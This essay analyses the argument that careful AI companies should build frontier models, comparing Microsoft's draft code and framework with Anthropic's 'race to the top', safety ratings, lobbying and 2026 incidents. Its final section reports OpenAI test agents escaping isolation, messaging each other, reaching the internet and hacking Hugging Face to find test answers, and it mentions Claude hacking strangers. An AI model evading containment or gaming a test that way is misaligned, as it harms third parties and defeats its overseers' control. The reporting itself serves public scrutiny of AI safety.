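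The code also covers less than a customer might assume. It applies to MAI models wherever operators deploy them, but Microsoft says it does not extend to other companies' models just because Microsoft uses or hosts them. Hennis advises buyers to treat the code as evidence of a supplier's position rather than as a control, because they can't verify it. For the care premise, the draft is likewise evidence of what Microsoft intends, and only the models it trains in 2027 can provide evidence of what it does.

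Microsoft's draft code for its models also does not govern how fast the company develops them. Microsoft published the draft while Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk were calling for slower development, as Bishop noted in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (2026). When Herrera asked Suleyman that day about a safety pact between companies, Suleyman declined to say whether Microsoft was involved. He called for companies to coordinate by disclosing to responsible third parties how capable their models are. This could make a slowdown easier to arrange, but it would not require any company to slow down.

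### The promise to stop

On 30 November 2026 Suleyman went further, telling Axios that if developers can't align a system, "we should stop entirely", because the goal is to improve human wellbeing (The News International, *Microsoft executives draw a red line*, 2026). International Business Times contrasted this with Amodei's view that stopping or pausing AI is "infeasible". The two men were partly answering different questions, since Suleyman was describing what companies should do and Amodei was describing what they can be persuaded or forced to do.

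Suleyman's promise to stop even if rivals carry on fits the responsible-incumbent argument, although it seems to abandon the claim that "someone else will do it worse". The argument depends on the premise that a careful company would build a safer system than a careless one. If nobody can align a system, the two companies' versions may be about equally dangerous, and the argument no longer supports building it.

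It is hard to tell at what point Microsoft would stop, because Suleyman's wording changes. In December 2025 the test was whether a system had the potential to run away from its makers. In November 2026 it was whether developers can't align it. International Business Times paraphrased him as saying that companies should stop building models they "aren't sure they can control", which is stricter still. On that reading, his admission that no one has a reassuring answer would mean stopping work on general superintelligence now. On the loosest reading, Microsoft could continue until someone proved that alignment was impossible, and the proof might come in the form of a disaster. In his 2025 essay Suleyman asked how sure developers were that they would not lose control, "and who makes that assessment?" He did not answer, and a promise to stop is worth little without an answer.

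### Which premises Microsoft defends

| Premise | Nearest thing Microsoft's executives have said | What they leave undefended |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Less safe systems may develop faster | That the field would move just as fast without Microsoft |
| Care | Microsoft has been careful, and would stop where others might not | That it is more careful than the particular companies ahead of it |
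| Influence | Openness and a published code can help shift the industry | Why this takes frontier models |
| Speed | Go as fast as possible without doing harm | That Microsoft's entry doesn't hurry everyone else |
| No better option | Coordination is urgent, and embedded evaluators face several obstacles | Why Microsoft should build before trying the alternatives |
| Moral | Critics of a technology should help build it | Why someone who fears the result may take part |

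Microsoft puts most of its effort into supporting the care premise. Its evidence is mainly promises and a draft, and Suleyman's history is a reason for caution about both. In *The Coming Wave* he described how he and his colleagues at DeepMind tried for years, and failed, to secure independent oversight of their work inside Google. He could say the lesson was to join a company that already agreed with him, while sceptics could conclude that large companies tend to accept safety commitments only until these conflict with the business.

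To support the claim that rivals would take its place if it stopped, Microsoft can point to a widespread expectation that someone will build superintelligence soon. MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026) reports that the code's drafters expect AI to surpass people at most tasks in the next decade and call controlling it one of the greatest challenges humanity has faced. This forecast about the whole field assumes that Microsoft and its rivals all keep building, so it can't show what would happen if one of them stopped.

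The biggest gap in Microsoft's version of the argument is speed. The argument is usually about a company that would have to give up a leading position, but Microsoft, despite its size, came late to building frontier models, so it has to justify entering the race, which is harder than justifying staying in. Another rich competitor bids for the same researchers and chips and gives the others another reason to hurry. Goldman and Kahn report that Microsoft had already hired researchers from Google, DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic for the new team. Suleyman's constraint of doing no harm covers what Microsoft's own systems might do, but not how the company's entry affects its competitors' pace.

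### Paying for the rivals

Microsoft also finances OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it would have to be more careful than for the argument to apply to it. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, a stake then worth about $135 billion. The following month, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud. Suleyman described his position as "a best-of-both environment", with Microsoft free to pursue superintelligence itself while working closely with OpenAI.

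This makes it hard for Microsoft to argue that it should build AI because it is more careful than its rivals. If OpenAI and Anthropic are so careless that the world needs Microsoft to build in their place, Microsoft has been supplying careless companies with money and data centres. If they are careful enough to deserve the money, the safety case for another competitor is weak. eWeek's *Microsoft AI Chief Calls Claude Consciousness Speculation ‘Dangerous’* (2026) reports that Suleyman called the passages about possible consciousness in Claude's constitution, the document Anthropic uses to shape its model's behaviour, "really, really dangerous". Microsoft had already agreed to invest in Anthropic when he said this.

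Microsoft could reply that its money is replaceable too. Other investors were eager to fund Anthropic in 2025, so refusing would have changed little. This argument is weaker for Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, when far fewer people wanted to fund that kind of research.

Microsoft's best reply is that having its own models gives it bargaining power. A company that depends on OpenAI's models can hardly refuse to sell one it considers unsafe, because its own products would stop working. If it has good models of its own, it can refuse, and the supplier knows it. Microsoft's self-sufficiency could therefore make its partners more careful. This is a real safety reason for building models in-house, and it doesn't require Microsoft to think badly of the companies it funds.

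To use that power, though, Microsoft would have to set conditions, such as refusing to host any model unless its developer had shown that the model accepts shutdown and keeps an honest record of its actions. The draft code does not cover hosted models. The reply also supports models good enough to switch to, which may be some way behind the best.

### Limited systems in a world with unlimited ones

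The other difficulty would remain even if Microsoft owned no part of any rival. If every MAI model were narrow, obedient and easy to switch off, another company could still build a general system with none of those limits. This is the collective action problem that Suleyman describes. Limits may even put a company at a disadvantage. Suleyman told Albergotti that keeping people in control would mean giving up some capability.

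Part of the answer may be commercial. Albergotti argues that Microsoft's business customers aren't asking for superintelligence and would be happy with "average intelligence with superhuman reliability", because they can't hand important work to a system that behaves unpredictably. If he is right, controllable systems could win much of the market, and investors would have less reason to fund uncontrollable ones. But customers pay for everyday reliability. A model could handle invoices for years without a mistake and still carry a small risk of catastrophe that no customer ever notices. Some buyers, including armed forces, may also want the most capable system available.

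Microsoft's stronger reply is that a safe alternative would make it much easier politically for governments to ban uncontrolled superintelligence. Suleyman believes that humanist superintelligence can deliver almost all the benefits of AI while avoiding the most extreme risks. A ban now seems to mean giving up new medicines and cheap energy, which few politicians will accept. If Microsoft could show that Suleyman is right and a safe substitute were on sale, a ban would mean giving up far less, and companies that had already switched would have a reason to lobby for it.

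That is a good argument for building limited systems, but it relies on governments to make and enforce the rule and on other countries to go along. It also doesn't require Microsoft to lead, because a medical system that cures patients while staying under human control would support the argument just as well a year behind the frontier.

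## How Anthropic uses the argument: the "race to the top"

Microsoft's executives don't explain why safety work should need frontier models. Anthropic has offered a reason since March 2023. At first the company wanted the strongest models mainly to study them, but now it mainly wants to be near the frontier so that it can change how other companies behave.

### From studying models to changing the industry

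The earliest full statement is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Several of the company's founders had shown in 2019 that models become predictably more capable when trained with more computation, and had then led the training of GPT-3. The computation used to train the largest models was growing tenfold each year, so they expected rapid progress to continue. They wrote that they might have preferred a transition lasting centuries, but had to prepare for the one they expected. This is an early form of the replacement premise. Their evidence was a trend across the field, which doesn't show how much the trend depended on any one group. The founders themselves had done a good deal to start it.

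Anthropic joined in to do research on large models. These differ from small ones in ways that are hard to foresee, and some of the worst dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also work only on large models, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to criticise and correct its own answers using a written list of principles. If alignment proved difficult but possible, Anthropic would find and spread safe ways to train models. If it proved impossible, the company would gather the evidence and "sound the alarm", and it thought that only people working with large models could produce convincing evidence.

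Anthropic saw a danger in this plan. It wrote that safety research must not speed up the release of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. In 2023 it leaned towards caution. It had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, then used it for research and began releasing it only when the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. It also generally did not publish work that made models more capable, though people still dispute whether it ever promised not to push the frontier.

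The researcher Andy Matuschak found the essay unpersuasive in his notes on it, titled *Anthropic*. He saw no discussion of the incentives that would push founders, funders and staff to accelerate. He also asked whether, and why, other laboratories would pay attention to the safety work Anthropic published. In 2023 Anthropic explained how it could learn to build AI safely, but said little about how that would make anyone else's AI safer.

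By January 2026, influence had a larger place in the argument. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) sets out the "calculated bet" described earlier. Part of the constitution had already come out by accident in late 2025, when a user named Richard Weiss persuaded Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values. Amanda Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used the document in training (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*), so Anthropic trains Claude on the company's own justification for building it.

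In the same passage, Askell and colleagues call commercial success central to Anthropic's mission because it pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. By this reasoning, revenue contributes to safety, so it is hard to name a profitable decision that the bet would rule out.

People also interpret the bet as a stronger claim than the one Anthropic made. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) summarised it as the view that safety-focused companies should "lead" rather than step aside. The constitution says only that they should be "at the frontier".

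Amodei gave his fullest account in November 2026, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He starts from the fact that a sizeable number of organisations can build powerful AI. He argues that a great deal then depends on how they build it, and that a careful company can reduce the total risk below what it would have been if the company had never existed. The responsible-incumbent argument depends on this comparison, and Amodei makes it explicitly. But his conclusion doesn't follow unless something makes the careful company's habits spread. Otherwise, if ten organisations can build powerful AI and one of them is careful, the other nine are still as careless as before.

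Amodei uses "race to the top" to describe a process in which other companies adopt published safety techniques, talented people prefer responsible employers, and the public gets better information about the risks. He insists that the phrase does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. CA23 argues that such a rush is Anthropic's real strategy.

He also admits that the strategy partly works against itself, because a leading company has more influence over others but also speeds up the whole field. It therefore matters how much a company needs to lead, and Anthropic has been inconsistent about this. In October 2026 Amodei wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. Constantin (2026), in *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*, reported this as a claim that the strategy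 only works there. A month later, Amodei wrote in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, but less powerfully. He gives no estimate of the difference, and without one nobody can say whether the extra influence is worth the extra speed.

### Research that needs the strongest models

The research reason from 2023 has held up fairly well. Anthropic predicted that serious problems might show up only in highly capable systems, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 behaved in ways that nobody could have studied in the models of 2023. But those agents belonged to OpenAI, so the world learned about the problem without needing Anthropic's frontier models.

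Outsiders can also study a frontier model if its developer gives them access. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors with access like an employee's, and in October it began working with staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. If METR's staff can find faults this way, a safety researcher doesn't need to found a frontier company to find them. Anthropic could answer that some developer had to grant this access first, and that no law forced it to. That answer is fair for now, but Amodei also wants legislation to require such access everywhere. If he gets it, one of Anthropic's original reasons for building frontier models will become much weaker.

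Having the strongest model first also let Anthropic give cyber defenders a head start, which a company further back couldn't have done. According to Amodei, Anthropic had its Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, in February 2026. Until June it gave them only to a small group of cyber defence partners while it built stronger safeguards. In October, Constantin reports, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting such weaknesses. Defenders therefore had some months to repair their systems before a comparable model existed outside Anthropic's control. This is the best single piece of evidence for building at the frontier, but it assumes that Anthropic's progress did not speed up the rival model's development.

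Publishing safety research is a slower way to spread it, and rivals probably adopt some kinds more readily than others. In 2023 Anthropic mentioned a long-running debate over whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it towards the better ones, counted as safety research, since it also makes money. Anthropic thought it counted. Almost every developer adopted the method, since customers like a model that follows instructions. A technique that only reduces the chance of a rare disaster lacks that appeal, so its spread would depend more on a company setting an example.

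### Customers and recruits

Amodei's most concrete example of how the race works is hiring. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. After a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in it.

Amodei's claim is plausible, because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, but it is impossible to check because he names no company, practice or date. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the mechanism and thinks its effects are usually good. He worries, though, that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will cite whatever practice they think the company wants to hear about, and so give its rivals a false impression of what matters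 to recruits.

Hiring can also weaken safety at other companies. If the people who care most about safety go to Anthropic, its rivals lose employees who would have argued for caution. Those rivals may then copy the one safety practice that their job candidates mentioned, but have fewer people who would insist on the rest. Whether the industry gains depends on which effect is larger, and neither Amodei nor his critics offer any measurements.

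The evidence about customers is weaker. Amodei says only that a similar dynamic sometimes exists with them, and in his best-documented example, customers reward looser safeguards. Anthropic filters requests that might help someone make a biological weapon so strictly that biologists joke about it, and Amodei says rivals sometimes use this as a selling point against the company. He says the filters matter because Anthropic has seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons, but a chemistry department that can't get its question answered doesn't see those attempts.

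Anthropic's commercial success could still help less directly. If a company keeps strict filters and overtakes OpenAI anyway, it shows that safeguards don't ruin a business, so its rivals can't use that as an excuse for weaker safeguards. This works only if they believe the safeguards were compatible with the success. They may conclude that Anthropic succeeded because its models are good at programming, and that it would have done even better without the filters.

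### What rivals copied, and why

The imitation of published policies is the easiest effect to trace. Three of Anthropic's practices later appeared at other companies, but in each case governments, accidents or both were also pushing the industry in the same direction.

| Practice | Anthropic | Other companies | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework: a policy on which safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable | September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024; Meta and Microsoft, February 2025 | British request for safety policies, October 2023; pledge at the Seoul summit, May 2024 |
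| Public document on how models should behave | May 2023; much longer version, January 2026 | OpenAI, May 2024; Microsoft's draft, September 2026 | Hacking campaigns by AI agents, 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators | Commitment in September 2026, first evaluators in October | OpenAI, November 2026 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face; White House accord on superintelligence |

Anthropic called its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. OpenAI published its own version three months later, when no law required one, which fits Amodei's theory. But the British government had asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in autumn 2023, so the rival explanation, that companies were responding to governments, fits just as well. The later cases look more like a response to governments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to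 publish frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, the month Meta and Microsoft published theirs.

Anthropic may have influenced other companies' frameworks, although Dubach is right that their similarity doesn't prove it. Officials find it much easier to demand something that a company is already doing, because nobody can tell them it is impossible. The companies in Seoul promised to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and to hold back if they couldn't keep a model's risk below them, much as Anthropic had done the year before. Anthropic may have supplied the template while governments supplied the pressure. That would be real influence, though Anthropic would have to share the credit, including with METR, which helped develop the idea of such policies and has never built a frontier model.

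The case of embedded evaluators is more recent and easier to follow. OpenAI had its own reason to act. In August, before Amodei published his proposal, it paused training for two weeks and tightened its security after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* The proposal came in mid-September, and Altman and Musk responded favourably within days, as Karpf reported. The White House accord, which advocated similar steps across the industry, followed by mid-October. In November OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four outside organisations, including METR, would work inside the company.

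The accident and the accord would probably have led OpenAI to accept more outside scrutiny anyway. They are a weaker explanation for why it chose this form two months after Anthropic did, with one of the same evaluators. This is the strongest of the three cases for the race to the top, because the practice was new and specific and Altman welcomed the proposal before the government took it up.

This kind of influence can also lower standards, because rivals that follow Anthropic's example when it tightens its policies have as much reason to follow it when it loosens them. Anthropic has since dropped a promise from its RSP to slow down or stop unilaterally, and critics say it was the first company to write a second, weaker framework for complying with the law.

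### Lawmakers

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that Anthropic has long argued that leading in AI gives a company influence in Washington, which it can use to press for adequate rules. The company's record with legislators is long enough to test this theory. Amodei gave his side in a post on X in early December 2026, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 translated in full in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026).

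SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe. Amodei says he worked on it for hours a day over several weeks, while running a company of 500 people, and wrote several alternative versions himself. He had concluded that the governor would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral, and Anthropic did not yet count as large. Anthropic proposed amendments that it hoped other companies could accept, but they still refused. Anthropic then sent a cautiously supportive letter and Amodei telephoned the governor, who vetoed the bill.

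The next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Amodei says Anthropic contributed an earlier, stronger draft, but that legislators had to weaken it until one other large company would at least stay neutral.

His account both supports and undermines the influence premise. Large companies evidently have power over AI legislation, and in 2024 Anthropic was too small to have much. But in both years, the outcome depended on a company that didn't want the law. A frontier company seems to have much more power to stop a bill than to pass one, so a careful company at the frontier helps most when it replaces one that would have objected. It helps less if all the objectors remain.

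Amodei credits SB 53 with opening the way for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and says that Anthropic had a key part in an Illinois law that he considers the strongest in the country. He adds that in mid-2026 Anthropic became the first large AI company to support mandatory tests and audits that could block a model's release. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead accuses Anthropic of lobbying against strong regulation. Whether people see the amendments to SB 1047 as lobbying of this kind or as an attempt to rescue the bill depends on whether they think it could have passed without them. Amodei also claims that safety advocates helped to create an organised anti-regulation coalition by pushing too strong a bill, and whether people accept this depends on the same disagreement about what was politically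 possible.

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress. Hashim objected to three features. Evaluators could certify themselves without meeting any standard. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to stop a dangerous model, and the bill would require the court to consider the harm of blocking the model but not the harm of allowing it. The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and the Illinois law for which Amodei takes some credit.

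Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the draft caused a backlash that put Anthropic on the defensive. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft translated an earlier proposal into legal language, was never a complete wish list and would change. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that people who circulate a bill are showing what they would settle for. Mowshowitz also rejected Cimino's comparison of the power to block models with existing powers over workplace and chemical hazards. He thought the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards, because a frontier AI accident could be irreversible.

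Amodei has since taken responsibility for the draft, which he says he had not read, and calls its override of state law too broad. He still defends the role of the courts, arguing that agencies with unlimited power to approve products often become lax, while agencies that must justify themselves to a judge are more rigorous. That is a reasonable point about institutions, but it doesn't explain why the draft requires the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model and not the possible harm from leaving it in use.

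By that time lawmakers also had other reasons to act. Hashim attributes the political change to a summer of rogue AI incidents and to warnings from employees. Advocates without models of their own were now asking for more than Anthropic was. Anthropic's influence as an AI developer had helped pass a modest law in 2025, when regulation was unpopular, but it was less obviously useful in late 2026, when the company was proposing less to Congress than the advocates thought they could get.

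### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

The leaked bill led to the most direct public test of Anthropic's theory so far. On 19 October, Nathan Calvin, the chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote that the company's response still avoided the main issue. He listed nine things that he thought contradicted how the company describes itself, and Mowshowitz reproduced the list.

Four of them concern speed. Anthropic had set up a team to design its own chips, signed deals for $500 billion of computing power and devoted a great deal of computing to accelerating AI research, and it reported that Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. Two concern weaker promises, the changes to the RSP and the separate compliance framework, which Calvin says has no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. The remaining three are about what Anthropic told the government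 and the public:

- It wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude had hacked strangers came from a faulty set-up and were not evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from this letter.
- After the White House accord, it commented that "you can't do safety from second place".
- It circulated the draft bill.

Amodei replied two days later and thanked Calvin for criticism he considered sincere. He listed nine decisions from the past year that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer: its work on SB 53 and other state laws, its strict biological filters, the delay to Mythos, his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a clash with the Department of War, its support for export controls, its refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control, its detailed safety reports, and a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. He thought the Mythos delay alone had probably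 lost Anthropic a significant part of a lead of several months.

On Calvin's own points, Amodei said the chips, computing deals and automated research were ordinary business and predated his call for slower development. He defended the changes to the company's frameworks as necessary for flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the "second place" comment and the draft bill better.

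Calling the spending ordinary business is a weak defence of a company that justifies itself by being unusual. The spending may be consistent with the theory, since a company that wants to stay at the frontier has to buy computing power like the others. But accepting this defence means conceding Calvin's point that the theory permits most of what a company without a safety mission would do. Taken literally, the "second place" comment means that Anthropic has to be first, which Amodei's footnote in November contradicts.

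Amodei's list, which includes delaying Anthropic's best model and turning away customers, is also better evidence that the company takes care than that it influences its rivals. To show influence, Anthropic would have to point to a rival that delayed a model because Anthropic had, and most of the nine items led to no such response. The state laws come closest, because they bind companies that never wanted to follow Anthropic's example.

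Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were costly and doesn't think any of them was a scheme. He suspects that in several cases Anthropic had little choice, for other legitimate reasons that the public can't see, which would make those decisions weaker evidence of its character. He also thinks a good deal depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. If careful operations and sincere concern are enough, he thinks Anthropic is doing well and can correct its mistakes. If the difficulties go much deeper, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone.

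In December he extended the argument to the race to the top. He argues that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to run the race to the top, and so draws its competitors into both races. This might be a good trade if the top were high enough to prevent a catastrophe, but he thinks Anthropic's is "woefully inadequate". The industry would then converge sooner on a standard that fails, which could leave everyone in danger even if the race to the top works exactly as Amodei describes.

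### Anthropic and Microsoft compared

Both companies want to be at the frontier and both promise to be careful there, but they expect different things to follow.

| | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What leading would achieve | Powerful AI that people can control, and independence from OpenAI | Higher safety standards at rival companies, research on the strongest models and a voice in legislation |
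| How care would spread | Disclosure to third parties, a published code, and a safe product that makes it easier to ban unsafe ones | Recruits, customers, published policies, evidence for lawmakers and shared research |
| Premises it argues for | Mostly care | Care and influence |
| Premises it mostly assumes or leaves out | Influence, speed and replacement | Replacement, which it supports mainly with the general trend in AI |
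| On speed | Go as fast as possible without doing harm | Admits that being ahead accelerates the field, and says that its record justifies the strategy |
| On better options | Calls for coordination, and says that companies should stop if they can't align AI | Calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, but wants governments to limit the pace |

Microsoft's argument could hold even if no other company imitated it, provided that its controllable systems were good enough for customers and governments to prefer them. Anthropic's argument depends much more on other companies. If they did not imitate it and governments passed no new laws, Anthropic could still claim credit for the safety of its own models and for the months it gave to cyber defenders, but it would lose its main justification for keeping a lead that makes everyone else hurry.

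## Is the company more careful than the one that would replace it?

Microsoft and Anthropic both assume that if they left the field, a less careful company would take their place. Their defenders often picture the most reckless company in the field replacing them, but several companies would probably do so, and most of them would be less reckless than that.

### Who would fill the gap

If Anthropic announced that it would train no more models, its researchers would soon have other offers. If Amodei is right that many of them chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, few would pick a company known for ignoring safety. OpenAI and Google could offer them safety teams and models near the frontier. Some would go to governments or to nonprofits such as METR, and others would start companies, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI.

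The computing power would go to whoever paid for it. Anthropic has promised to buy cloud capacity from Microsoft, for example, which Microsoft would instead sell to the next bidder or use for its own models. This favours the richest developers, careful or not, so computing power is the resource from which a careless company could gain most.

Customers would want a model that does the same work. Businesses that use Claude for programming would mostly move to OpenAI or Google, whose models are closest in ability, though some would choose cheaper models that anyone can download and run. Those models are improving quickly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicted that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, would soon match the abilities of the agents that had attacked Hugging Face.

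The replacement premise holds up fairly well for Anthropic's own business, because others would soon do its work if it stopped. It is harder to say whether the whole field would advance as fast without Anthropic, which depends on how much the company speeds up its rivals.

Microsoft's case is different because its own models are not yet at the frontier. If it stopped building them, it would keep buying models for its products from OpenAI and Anthropic. In June 2026 Suleyman said that Microsoft wanted to "eliminate" what it pays Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*). Microsoft is building its models partly to replace Anthropic's, so if it stopped, Anthropic would be one of the main companies to take its place.

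The main comparison is with the companies that would take over most of Anthropic's work if it left. The least careful company is a poor comparison because it is in the race either way. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, matters to the argument only to the extent that Anthropic's departure would make it stronger, for example by freeing data centres for it to rent.

### What the ratings show

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the most detailed public ratings. The institute is a nonprofit that called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, so it has no reason to flatter the industry. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, from public documents and a survey of the companies, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and "existential safety" (plans for keeping control of very advanced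 AI). Seven experts then graded each company in each area from A to F against absolute standards, and the institute averaged their grades, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0.

The scores for the top three are from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), and the earlier scores are from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
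|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.10 (D), sixth | Fourth |
| xAI | 1.17 (D), fourth | Seventh (F) |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | Eighth (F) |
| Mistral | Not rated | Ninth (F) |

Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, came between Meta and xAI in July. The institute did not rate Microsoft in either edition.

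Anthropic's lead depends heavily on which company it is compared with. In December, Anthropic was 0.36 points ahead of OpenAI and 1.5 points ahead of xAI. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of Anthropic's work went to OpenAI, three tenths to Google DeepMind and a fifth to xAI. The average score of those companies, weighted by their shares, would be about 2.0, which is about two thirds of a point below Anthropic's. That is a real advantage, but less than half of Anthropic's lead over xAI. The grades are experts' opinions about company practices, so nobody can convert them into chances of disaster.

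Anthropic's lead is also uneven. It came first in five of the six areas in July, but lost to OpenAI on risk assessment because OpenAI ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers. In existential safety, the area closest to the fears behind the argument, the top three companies all got a D in December, and no company got more than a C- in July. The panel also criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", although the company limits the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

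It seems unlikely that the experts simply like Anthropic, since one of them founded Encode, the advocacy group whose chief strategy officer published the list of complaints about Anthropic in October. A more serious problem is that the panel could grade only what it could see, which gives a company that publishes a great deal an advantage over one that is equally careful in private. As eWeek points out, the scores don't certify how safely any model behaves in use. The institute also stopped collecting evidence weeks before the most serious incidents of the year came to light.

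A second study used a different method and also ranked Anthropic first. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' published safety policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%. Microsoft presumably scored no higher, since METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists it among the twelve companies that had such a policy at the time.

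Anthropic is probably the most careful of these companies on paper, and modestly more careful than the company most likely to replace it. There is much less evidence about Microsoft, and most of it comes from the company's own policy.

### Microsoft's framework and its rivals'

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) commits the company to testing its most capable models during training, before release and at least every six months afterwards. The first tests measure general abilities such as reasoning and software engineering. If a model does well enough on them, staff assess whether it could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or carry out destructive cyberattacks, and whether it could do expert work by itself. They rate each danger low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft will not release a model with a high or critical rating until safeguards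 lower the rating to medium or low.

Under Microsoft's rules, a model is high risk for autonomy if it can do several days' worth of general human work and handle complicated errors along the way, or if it can do the vast majority of coding tasks as well as an expert. Models already write most of the code at the major AI companies, so if Microsoft reaches the frontier, its models will probably qualify as high risk, and the company will have to apply its rules in earnest.

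In February 2026 Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the list of dangers, but it has set no thresholds for either. It says it is still researching how to test for loss of control and how much of that risk to accept. The gap is striking because Microsoft's head of AI regards control as the central problem. His team's later Code of Conduct does contain rules about accepting shutdown, but those rules don't establish when a model is too dangerous to release.

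In the framework, Microsoft promises that if it finds a risk it can't reduce enough, it will pause both development and deployment until it can. The text makes no exception for what competitors are doing. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause by themselves, in some cases by making them depend on competitors.

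Rivals do affect Microsoft's risk ratings in a less obvious way. When its staff judge how dangerous a model is, they may count only the help it gives beyond what existing tools provide, including models that anyone can download. If another company releases a model that can help with cyberattacks, an equally capable Microsoft model may get a lower rating. This makes some sense, since withholding help that is freely available protects few people. But it means that careless companies can loosen Microsoft's standard even if its wording stays the same.

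The table sets Microsoft's framework beside the reviewers' comments on five other companies.

| Company | Stronger points | Weaker points |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Promises to pause, whatever rivals do | No thresholds for loss of control; executives have the final decision |
| Anthropic | Detailed policy; commitment to outside audits | Weakened its promise to pause; thresholds lack numbers |
| OpenAI | Broad testing, with outsiders involved | Leaders can overrule its safety advisers |
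| Google DeepMind | Covers misalignment and use inside the company | Unclear who could halt a release against executives' wishes |
| Meta | More detail on how harm could happen | No way of auditing whether it follows the policy |
| xAI | Has published a policy | Crossing a threshold triggers no set decision about release |

Microsoft shares several of these weaknesses. Like Anthropic, it describes its thresholds without numbers, and its executives make the final decisions, as at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its promise to pause is firmer than theirs, but Microsoft has never been close enough to the lead for the promise to hold it back much. Anthropic also made a firm promise when it was smaller.

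### The incidents of 2026

Company policies describe intentions, so the incidents of 2026 are better evidence of what happens when companies try to carry out those intentions with a capable model. The worst of these incidents happened at the company most likely to replace Anthropic.

In July, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models with some of the usual safeguards turned down. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They found ways to reach each other and the internet, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three learned in six days on OpenAI's premises. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers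 think that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

The company's handling of the warnings is better evidence of how careful it is than the break-in. By OpenAI's account, an internal team noticed an agent leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant, and the tests resumed after repairs. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had made the attack public. OpenAI then disclosed its part in the attack, called the incident a "warning shot", and locked away the model that had driven it.

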